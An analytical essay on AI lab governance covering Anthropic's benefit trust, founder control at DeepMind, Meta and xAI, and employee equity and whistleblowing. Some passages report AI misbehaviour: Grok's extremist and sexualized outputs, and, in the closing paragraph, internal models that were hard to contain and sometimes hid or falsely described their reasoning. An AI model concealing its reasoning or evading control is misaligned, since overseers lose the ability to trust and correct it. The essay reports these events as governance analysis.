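The original trustees had close ties to AI safety and to charities that try to do the most good per dollar. Paul Christiano had founded an AI safety research group, and Jason Matheny ran RAND. Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah and Zach Robinson all ran charitable organizations. Shah is the only one of the five still on the trust. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, leaving three trustees until Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined in June 2025.

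Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined the trust in the summer of 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who also advises the government on national security, joined in October. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it intends the trustees to have expertise in fields including AI safety, but none of the four current trustees has made a career in AI safety. Christiano, who has made his career in that field, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

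Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body, "not an AI safety body," which seems fair. Still, Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve, which has to make unpopular decisions while markets panic, and that might be better preparation for a fight with management than a career in AI research. But a trust without an AI safety specialist depends more on others to tell it when a model is dangerous.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Cuéllar's seat was still empty in October. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced anything he did as a trustee. But his move shows that a trustee with no Anthropic stock may not be financially disinterested, since they can still hope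 to work there. Barring trustees from jobs at Anthropic for a few years after they leave the trust would be an easy fix.

The trust has also been slow to appoint directors. Under the original plan, an earlier version of the trust would have elected its first director in 2023, but the first seat was not filled until 2024, when Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, took it. The trust later chose Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. By elimination, loops infers that it also chose Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

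Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the trust hadn't replaced him by October 7. This left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest, so his side could have won any vote that split along those lines. The trust therefore lacked a working majority for more than four months, while Anthropic was preparing its share offering and publishing a disputed risk report. There is no sign that the board split this way, but the trust's main power is to elect directors, and it should probably have filled the seat faster.

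Even on a full board, the directors chosen by the trust would outnumber the others by only four to three. Management would need to persuade just one of those four to win a vote, and it can talk to them far more often than the trustees can.

The board has a safety and risk committee, which consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October. Narasimhan comes from an industry that tests its products for years before selling them, so he may be more patient with delays than most directors. But neither man is an AI safety specialist.

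The board has to consult the trust about changes to the safety policy, so the trust's clearest formal role in a safety decision came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment. The trustees' advice isn't public. They may have improved the new policy, objected without success, or agreed with it.

Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that giving five people so much responsibility was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He thought the founders' role in choosing the original trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Four of the original five trustees have left, so the founders' influence now depends more on the consultation rule and on whom the trustees think the company would welcome.

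### The Claude that Anthropic didn't release in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but didn't release it that year. In March 2023, the company said it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead, and had begun to offer Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. By then, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and become the most famous AI company in the world.

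This decision is the best evidence that Anthropic's leaders would give up a commercial lead to avoid speeding up a race. But the trust can't have caused it, because the founders made it when the board had no director appointed to protect the company's mission. The trust's forerunner, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, had existed on paper since 2021, but it wasn't due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic was still working out the committee's legal form and considering candidates for it.

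The founders might have been a little more careful because they knew that a committee would eventually judge them. Much more likely, the same beliefs led them to hold back the model and to set up the trust. If so, Anthropic's early caution is evidence of what its founders believed, but very little evidence of how its structure affects its decisions.

The decision also seemed to give up less at the time than it does now, because nobody knew that a chatbot would attract 100 million users within months. Anthropic was a young research company without a large business to protect or public stockholders pressing for quarterly sales. Google, an ordinary listed company, was also holding back a chatbot in 2022, so a lab didn't need an unusual governance structure to be cautious before ChatGPT.

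A similar decision today would be a much harder test, because Anthropic now has so much revenue that holding back an important new model for ten months could cost it many billions of dollars.

### The Pentagon's terms

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Dario Amodei to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose or lose a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted to keep prohibiting the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. One of its reasons was that current models weren't reliable enough to control such weapons.

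Amodei refused the demand in a public statement under his own name. The government then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with defense contractors. Anthropic sued over the label.

Anthropic kept this restriction under heavy pressure and at some loss to itself. The trust existed by then and had chosen some of the directors, so it could have played a part. But Amodei handled the negotiations and announced the refusal, and the trustees took no visible role. He had set out his fears about AI-powered surveillance and autonomous weapons in an essay the month before. It is hard to believe that he would have accepted the Pentagon's terms if the trust hadn't existed.

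The structure may have helped Amodei less directly. Investors elected only one director, so those who wanted to settle couldn't easily replace him. In an ordinary startup, where investors often have most of the votes, a chief executive who picked a fight with the government might have lost his job. This is a real advantage of Anthropic's structure, though the founders' seats on the board also protected Amodei.

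It is hard to infer Anthropic's motives from the money at stake. The contract was small compared with the company's sales, and the supply-chain label was a much greater threat than losing it. But the refusal also won admirers among customers and AI researchers, and Claude's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart that weekend. A company that cared only about profit might still have given in, since the government can do a business a lot of damage, but this isn't certain.

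The dispute also showed that pressure can come from the government, a possibility the trust's designers had said little about. They were mainly trying to protect the mission from stockholders. Trustees can replace a director who gives in to the government, or support one who doesn't, but they can't stop the government from punishing the company.

### The August risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it assesses how dangerous its models are and how well its safeguards work. It also considers how much AI has sped up its own research, because if models improve twice as fast, six months of safety work has to be done in three.

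In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to AI helping with the research. In a separate review that month, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. METR had already questioned the report's methods by late October, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

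Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold covers both observed and expected speedups, and Anthropic said it wasn't relying on what it had observed from current models. It could therefore accept that the threshold applied without conceding that current models had already produced such a speedup.

The error in the August report could have been an honest mistake, because nobody has a settled way to measure how much AI speeds up research. But the error was convenient for a company about to sell shares, and outsiders corrected it. Directors and trustees without stock should be well placed to catch this sort of problem.

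It isn't publicly known whether the trustees tried to influence Anthropic's safety decisions. The trust can request an outside review of a risk report and has a say in choosing the reviewers, so the trustees may have helped bring about METR's criticism. If they did, this would be the best example so far of the trust improving a safety decision. But Anthropic's management had also promised to host outside evaluators, and OpenAI has given METR access without having such a trust.

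The share offering may have done more to produce the November announcement, which Anthropic made in an amended prospectus. Rijo reports that an earlier amendment had already added new AI safety text at the start of the month, before METR published its estimate. A company that leaves something important out of a prospectus can be liable for investors' losses, so Anthropic's lawyers had a strong reason to mention the threshold whatever the trustees thought. If so, investor-protection rules made Anthropic more open about a danger to the public.

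The trustees could still be useful in judging what Anthropic does next. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so the public can't fully check METR's reasoning. The trustees can ask to see the evidence, and they have no stock that would fall in value if the evidence looked bad.

### What the trust's silence means

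A trust that has never publicly opposed management might be weak, or it might never have had a good reason to object. Its silence is stronger evidence of weakness if a strong trust would often have clashed with these founders.

Suppose someone starts out thinking the trust is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a weak trust never clashes with management in public. If she thinks the founders have been careful, she might give even a strong trust only a 10% chance of a public clash by now. Seeing no clash should then lower her estimate that the trust is strong from 50% to about 47%. If she thinks the founders have been reckless enough to give a strong trust a 60% chance of a clash, her estimate should fall to about 29%.

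People who trust the founders will therefore learn almost nothing from the trust's record, while people who distrust them will see it as fairly strong evidence that the trust is weak. The lack of disputes is also less informative than it would be at OpenAI, because Anthropic said from the start that it didn't expect the trust to intervene in ordinary decisions. And trustees can influence a company privately. A chief executive who has to explain a release to Bernanke and Stubbs might prepare a better case for it, or drop a plan he would be embarrassed to defend.

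The vacancies are harder to excuse than the silence, because leaving a board seat empty for months can't be a sign that the founders were behaving well. It also made the trust weaker in the event of a dispute.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell told the Associated Press that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly." Anthropic has already suffered considerable losses in the Pentagon dispute, but the founders were willing to accept them, so the trust didn't have to do anything. The trust would face a real test only if the founders wanted to release a model that the trustees thought was too dangerous.

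In that case, the trust would have some advantages over OpenAI's old board. Its trustees have written rights to information and could act through experienced directors. Some of Anthropic's staff might also side with the trustees, since they joined a company that talks constantly about safety. But the trustees would be challenging seven founders who hired many of those employees and can ask them to vote the trust down. The trustees would need to explain the danger to employees before acting, which OpenAI's directors failed to do.

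The case for the trust is stronger if the founders leave. A new chief executive would have neither the founders' special share nor their personal authority, and the trust would still elect most of the board. But by then the trustees will have chosen their successors many times, always after consulting the company. Whether they could still oppose the company would depend heavily on whom they had chosen when there was no conflict with it.

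## Do labs controlled by a founder or a parent company decide differently?

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no trust or nonprofit that could overrule their owners. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, as does Elon Musk at xAI's parent, SpaceX. Owners with this much control can quickly stop a dangerous release, and they can usually afford the lost revenue. But if they want to go ahead, nobody inside the company can stop them. The public record has more examples of these owners pushing for speed than for caution.

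### DeepMind's bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, then a small London company, in 2014. DeepMind's founders got Google to agree to an ethics board and to keep their technology out of military use. Mustafa Suleyman was the founder most eager to press Google for the board, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of the lab.

*What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the founders later went further, proposing a partial spinout and a legal structure that nonprofits use. They argued that a single company shouldn't control such powerful AI. For a while they seemed to be making progress, since 9to5Google passed on a report that DeepMind, not Google, would keep control of any artificial general intelligence it built. But Google ended the talks in April 2021 and left an ethics board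 of mostly Google executives to review DeepMind's work.

An independent DeepMind might not have been more careful. Mallaby concludes that "the incentives for gradualism crumbled" once consumers took to ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis, the founder who ran DeepMind, told him a few months later, "This is wartime." A lab whose leader felt this way would probably have raced under any legal structure, and an independent one would also have had to find money for computers.

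Military work is the area where an independent DeepMind would most plausibly have decided differently. In February 2025, Google dropped a public promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026, it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini, its main AI model, on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reconsider (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Alex Turner, who worked on DeepMind's safety team, resigned over the deal in June after months of lobbying his superiors.

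But Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining Google's new position on weapons, so he might have signed the same contract even if Google hadn't owned DeepMind. OpenAI made a similar deal despite its nonprofit parent.

### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, tests and known risks. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, it had promised governments to be open about such information. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available.

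Google DeepMind published a six-page model card on April 16, which critics found very thin, and added more detail on April 28. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul AI safety commitments.

Calling the release experimental was a poor excuse, because a model that could help with a weapon would be just as dangerous under that label. The late report doesn't prove that the tests were late or careless, but it was harmful because outsiders couldn't look for gaps in the testing until people had been using the model for weeks.

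Google's ownership doesn't explain the episode very well. That same spring, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Google's reporting also improved without a change of owner. In November 2025, the month it launched Gemini 3 Pro, it published a model card and a separate report under its safety framework. Public criticism may have helped, and since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model.

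### Google takes a closer hold of DeepMind

Under Google's 2025 safety framework, a model that reaches a warning threshold for a dangerous ability needs a response plan. Internal bodies, such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, review and approve the plan. These bodies can delay a release, but they are part of the company and have no power over its owners.

In August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, including the development of Gemini, and reports directly to Pichai, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the change shifted power from London to Google's headquarters in California. Google denied this and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

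Kavukcuoglu said the mission to build AI responsibly hadn't changed, but that "we must operate with absolute intention and velocity" (Axios, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*). In July, Hassabis had called for an AI standards body (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). Such a body would judge the lab's releases. Hassabis may still have influence as chairman, but he no longer runs the lab.

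A rich parent company should make it easier for a lab to delay a release. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so DeepMind doesn't depend on revenue from each new model. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports that Hassabis said at Davos in early 2026 that his lab felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about raising revenue. It also reports that OpenAI was testing ads and expected to lose $14 billion that year. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best model is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, but that Google could do very well without it.

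Google then survived a long delay. It had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026 and had missed three deadlines by August. But the engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed the model's weakness at coding, so the delay isn't evidence that Google would hold a model back that long for safety reasons.

Alphabet's wealth means that DeepMind doesn't have to race to survive, but its owners can still want it to beat its competitors. Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) reports that in April, after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, Brin addressed hundreds of employees and urged DeepMind to move faster. One engineer told Nolan of working 60-hour weeks to catch up. Fortune (2026) also found that the lab had organized itself more tightly around improving and selling Gemini, at the expense of long-term science.

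Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August to help found a public benefit corporation. He told the New York Times that working outside a public company gives a team room to make choices that aren't purely in its financial interest. Dean had spent 27 years at Google, so his opinion deserves some weight, but he was promoting his new company. Alphabet is one of its founding investors.

The change that bears most directly on safety came a few weeks later, when Google decided to move a team of about 90 people working on responsible AI out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that some employees feared the team would become less independent and worse at finding risks in new models. Darth Sahara's Russian-language account, *Google выводит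 команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), says the team's work includes assessing whether Gemini could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

The move has some merit because the people who assess a model's risks no longer work for the executive whose job is to finish it. OpenAI created that conflict when it put its safety teams under a research leader. But the assessors now work for people who have to make Google look good to governments, and they may find out about problems later because they are further from the researchers. An independent DeepMind could have kept the team or moved it somewhere else, but DeepMind had to accept Google's choice because Google owns it.

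### Zuckerberg's votes

Zuckerberg owns about 13.5% of Meta's shares but controls about 61% of the vote, because his shares carry ten votes each and the public's carry one. In a company with 1,000 shares, a founder with 135 ten-vote shares would have 1,350 votes, and everyone else would have 865. He would win every election but bear only 13.5% of any loss.

This arrangement could be very good for safety. Zuckerberg has spent more than $70 billion on virtual reality and related products that many stockholders disliked, and they couldn't make him stop. He could spend as much on delaying a dangerous model. Founder control also doesn't seem to be bad for investors. Lichtenberg cites data on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. In the three years after listing, shares of those with more than one class of stock outperformed shares of similar companies by about 19 percentage points.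 These returns don't measure harm to people who don't own the stock.

The drawback of founder control is that one person's mistakes go uncorrected. Suppose five directors each have a 70% chance of judging correctly whether a model is safe to release, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of them will be right 84% of the time, while a founder with the same judgment who decides alone will be right only 70% of the time. Real directors gain less from voting because they often rely on the same executives for information and so make the same mistakes. Meta's directors also know that Zuckerberg can replace them, which makes it harder for them to outvote him.

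Meta's safety framework, published in February 2025, sets some limits on models that could help with hacking or chemical and biological weapons. If a model would provide significant help toward a catastrophe but wouldn't quite make it possible, Meta says it won't release the model until it has reduced the risk. If the model would uniquely enable the catastrophe, Meta says it will stop development. Senior managers decide which description fits and don't need approval from anyone outside management.

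The framework matters most for decisions about weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own computers and train away its safeguards. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in 2023 and of the much larger Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Zuckerberg argued that open models let more people find flaws and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also had a business reason, since Meta, unlike OpenAI, didn't depend on selling access to its models.

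An owner's power to stop a release immediately is almost useless for open models like Meta's, because the company can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A careless owner can withdraw a closed model after an accident, but the decision to release an open one has to be right beforehand, so a second opinion is most useful for open releases.

Zuckerberg has since become more cautious about releasing model weights. In July 2025, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark without its weights, though it hoped to open later versions. Because Zuckerberg controls Meta, he could reverse a policy he had championed for years without having to fight investors. But keeping the weights private also made business sense, because Meta had started to spend enormous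 sums on AI researchers and Chinese competitors had learned from its open models.

Other evidence suggests haste. In August 2025, Reuters reported, citing anonymous sources, that Zuckerberg had scolded managers for being too cautious about chatbot companions and had complained that safety restrictions made the bots boring. Reuters also revealed internal rules that had allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed those rules after Reuters asked about them.

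In July 2026, Zuckerberg opposed calls to build tools that could slow AI down, while Meta's chief scientist signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement asking for them. At Meta, Zuckerberg's view becomes the company's, and a senior scientist who disagrees can only try to persuade him or leave. A founder can sincerely think such tools are unwise, perhaps because governments would abuse them.

### xAI and Grok

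Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking labs to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. Peterson reported in *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal* that xAI was a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC, with the stated aim of "a material positive impact on society and the environment." According to The Decoder, Nevada law also required a yearly outside assessment of whether xAI was meeting that aim and a public report on the results.

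xAI gave up this status in May 2024 without announcing it, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* describes the state records that revealed the change more than a year later. In the meantime hardly anyone noticed, and Fortune (2025) was still listing xAI among the public benefit corporations a full year after it had stopped being one.

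xAI bought Musk's social network, X, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's registration statement, which the company filed that May in order to sell shares to the public, lists it as a Texas corporation with Musk as chief executive. The offering left Musk with majority control and investors with limited legal rights, according to Scott (2026), in *SpaceX (SPAX) IPO Gives Musk Majority Control While Investors Face Losses*.

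The best-known failures of xAI's chatbot, Grok, all came between the change of status and the SpaceX merger.

| Date | What Grok did | What xAI did about it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions | Blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions, published the instructions and promised round-the-clock monitoring |
| July 2025 | Praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" | Deleted posts, turned off text replies on X, removed the instructions it blamed and apologized |
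| December 2025 to January 2026 | Edited photographs of real people, including children, into sexualized images | Limited image generation on X to paying users, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes |

The July response shows how quickly a small company with one boss can act. xAI shut off Grok's text replies within hours of the worst posts, with no committee to consult. It also released its next model, Grok 4, a day later, and didn't publish a safety report on it until late August. Musk, the owner, could stop the trouble quickly, but he had also helped to start it. Days before the failure, he had announced that Grok was much improved, and the new instructions had encouraged it to be politically incorrect.

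The image scandal is worse for the view that a single owner will step in. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualized images in eleven days. Musk could have turned the feature off at any point, but he joked about the trend at first, and xAI took about two weeks to impose serious limits. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and several governments were investigating. CNN reported that Musk had been unhappy about restrictions on the image generator and that three members of xAI's small safety staff had recently left.

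A former employee told The Verge in February 2026 that safety was "a dead org" at xAI. Musk replied that safety was everyone's job there and that he didn't want a powerless department that existed to calm outsiders. He has a point about powerless departments, but if everyone responsible for safety works for him, nobody is in a position to tell him he is wrong.

### Did dropping PBC status change anything?

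Musk controlled xAI both before and after its change of status in May 2024, so comparing the two periods is fairly clean, but the earlier one lasted only about fourteen months. xAI was already moving quickly. It released Grok in November 2023, within months of starting work on it, and published the weights of its first large model the following March. In April 2024, Grok produced a false headline on X about an Iranian missile strike on Tel Aviv.

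xAI's conduct didn't get visibly worse right after the change. In the same month, it signed the Seoul safety commitments, and in August 2024 Musk supported a California AI safety bill that OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed. The record looks worse from 2025 on. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework by about three months, and the serious Grok failures followed. It has also challenged California's transparency law for generative AI in court. *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, concerns that case.

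Most of this decline probably has other causes. Until December 2024, only paying subscribers to X could use Grok, which meant far fewer people saw its mistakes. Grok also couldn't edit photographs in 2023, and a benefit corporation with the same owner might well have added that feature too. The first big failure came a year after the legal change, which makes a direct link less likely, although a company that has stopped promising to benefit the public may become less careful gradually.

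The only definite loss is the yearly public report. xAI might have hired more safety staff to avoid embarrassment over a report on Grok's social impact, or it might have filled the report with praise for itself. The rest of the status had little force. As in Delaware, the public couldn't sue to enforce the company's stated purpose, and the stockholder with the most power to enforce it was Musk.

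## Do employees who own shares press for safety or for speed?

Even a founder who controls most of the votes needs employees to build the models, and employees at any lab can quit or speak out. At Anthropic they can also vote on a few matters, probably including whether to end the trust's power. Many of them know the models better than any director does. But employees also own stock, so they have the same financial reason as other stockholders to want a quick release.

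Employees who own shares seem to stay silent mainly when the company can take those shares away. OpenAI threatened departing employees with this until May 2024, and most of them signed agreements not to criticize the company. Since then, people at OpenAI and Anthropic have spoken out even though bad news could cost them money.

### What an employee loses by leaving

Startup employees usually gain ownership of their stock gradually, a process called vesting. A new employee typically waits a year for the first 25%, a wait known as a cliff, as Walker explains in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (2025). The rest then vests in small steps, often monthly over three more years. Anyone who leaves gives up whatever hasn't vested.

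Suppose a lab grants a new researcher $4 million of stock on these terms.

| When she leaves | Keeps, at the original price | Gives up, at the original price | Keeps, if the price has tripled | Gives up, if the price has tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 11 months | $0 | $4 million | $0 | $12 million |
| After 18 months | $1.5 million | $2.5 million | $4.5 million | $7.5 million |
| After 4 years | $4 million | $0 | $12 million | $0 |

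A rival lab can make up some or all of the loss. Suppose she leaves after 18 months for a job with a new $4 million grant. About $2.5 million of it will vest over the two and a half years that remained on her old grant. If the old lab's share price never rose, this covers her whole loss. If the price tripled, she is still $5 million worse off. Employees therefore have the most to lose by leaving when their lab's share price has risen sharply, which is also when its models are likely to be most powerful.

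Shares can be hard to sell even after they vest. Employees of a listed company like Google can sell them on the stock market, but those at a private company usually have to wait for it to arrange a tender offer. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock this way, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026). That is an average of about $11 million each, and about 75 people reached the limit of $30 million. Someone with $30 million can easily afford to resign on principle, so shares may discourage employees from doing so only until they can sell.

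Competition for staff has led some AI labs to shorten the vesting cliff, the time new employees must stay before they get any stock, so those who leave early lose less. OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and ended it that December, and xAI also shortened its own, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Nusca (2025) reports in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* that the change was meant to let new employees take risks without worrying about losing their jobs before they got any stock. OpenAI probably meant risky research projects, but the change should also help a new employee who wants to argue with her manager about safety.

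### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used to threaten departing employees with the loss of their vested stock. It asked them to sign a contract that barred them from ever criticizing the company. Even admitting that the contract existed would break it, according to a Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

Vox's Kelsey Piper then obtained hundreds of pages of OpenAI's documents and explained how the threat worked in a second article (reposted by North County Cruisers). Departing employees got a letter saying they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested stock. In two cases, the paperwork expired after seven days. When people asked for more time to get legal advice, OpenAI resisted, and most of them signed.

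One former employee refused the first version and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then told him he couldn't take part in future tender offers unless he signed. OpenAI could still truthfully say it had never taken back anyone's vested stock, but he might have had to wait years for another chance to sell.

The threat of losing the stock was much stronger than the ordinary incentive to protect its price. The researcher who leaves after 18 months with $4.5 million of vested stock would lose $45,000 if her criticism lowered the share price by 1%, but the full $4.5 million if she lost the stock itself.

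Sam Altman apologized the day after Vox's first report. He said that OpenAI had never taken back vested stock and that he hadn't known about the provision. But he had signed the April 2023 incorporation documents of the company that handled employees' equity. Those documents let the company cancel the vested stock of anyone it dismissed and decide who could join a tender offer. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took them as a sign that he did know. Chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so his signature doesn't prove that he knew, though it does make him responsible for the terms.

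Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019, so it lasted about five years while a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and a cap limited investors' profits. It isn't public whether the directors knew about the provision and accepted a policy that silenced people who might have warned the public, or missed it. Either is evidence that the old structure didn't protect the mission well.

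### Who refused, and how OpenAI backed down

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI when he resigned in April 2024. He risked stock that TIME valued at about $2 million and that he estimated was about 85% of his family's net worth. The confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still barred him from revealing the company's secrets.

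Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on how to control very capable AI, also criticized OpenAI before it changed its exit terms. When he left, he wrote that the company's safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products." The terms evidently didn't silence everyone, though people as prominent as Leike can probably find another well-paid job more easily than most.

On May 23, 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their vested stock, whether or not they had signed an agreement not to criticize the company. NBC Los Angeles (2024) reports that it also promised to stop enforcing the ban on criticism and to remove it from its standard paperwork. This didn't apply to mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticize the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore describes the release as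 covering "a majority" of past employees. The rest may include some of the best-informed people, since getting a mutual agreement probably takes some bargaining power.

The May memo left open whether OpenAI could exclude its critics from tender offers. In June, the company said it would no longer exclude former employees who worked for competitors, according to Newsio (2024). But current employees would come first if people wanted to sell more stock than investors had agreed to buy. Fortune (2024) pointed out that by December, Dario Amodei and two other Anthropic founders seemed to qualify for an OpenAI tender offer if they still owned any OpenAI stock.

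### The right to warn

Twelve days after OpenAI's memo, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that the labs had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" weren't enough to change this. Eleven of the thirteen had worked at OpenAI or still did, so they had first-hand knowledge of one such structure.

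They asked the labs not to ban criticism about risk or punish it by interfering with anyone's vested stock. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with a lab's board, regulators and an independent organization. If that channel didn't exist or had failed, they wanted employees to be able to go public without retaliation, even if they disclosed confidential information. They accepted that employees should protect trade secrets where possible.

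All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously, while five of the seven former ones gave their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any lab who signed by name. This suggests that people fear losing their job and any unvested stock more than they fear a small fall in the share price. The other two former OpenAI employees may have stayed anonymous because OpenAI hadn't yet changed its tender offer rules, or because they wanted to avoid publicity.

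Former employees have kept speaking out. In April 2025, twelve of them asked to give their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit and accused OpenAI of abandoning its mission, according to Fortune (2025). Current employees have also become bolder. In 2026, 394 people at OpenAI signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, though this took less courage than signing the 2024 letter because OpenAI endorsed the statement.

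### Resigning in public

Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade." His post reached more than 100 million views, and The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits it with getting three senators who disagreed about AI to support the same safety bill.

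Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic stock would have vested. Mills (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* as saying he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." This makes his warning more credible, since some people suspect that labs exaggerate the danger of AI to make their products sound powerful. He still owned stock in OpenAI, but a warning about the whole industry was unlikely to raise its value.

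Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, so his resignation doesn't show that it had been careless. He worried that a lab under pressure to race would have to compromise safety later, and that fear of OpenAI and China could become an excuse for continuing to race.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic didn't have a plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Anthropic was about to sell its shares to the public when he said this. Either his shares didn't deter him or he expected no punishment. Anthropic's chief executive has given similar warnings, so agreeing with Coxon was probably less risky there than at a lab whose leaders dismissed the danger.

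Resignations also remove worried people from the debates inside a lab. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's August 2024 estimate that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. If worried employees are the most likely to leave, the people who remain will tend to be more comfortable with speed, even if nobody changes their mind.

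Hiring can have the same effect. Anthropic has grown from a small group of safety researchers to more than 5,000 employees. For *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) spoke to three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said it had sometimes struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew. Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision and was still trying to make AI companies compete on safety. Five people are too few to represent the company, but those who joined when it was worth hundreds of billions of dollars probably don't all have the same motives as those who joined in 2021.

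### Doubts about unreleased models

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). In internal tests, researchers had found these models very hard to contain or control. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it.

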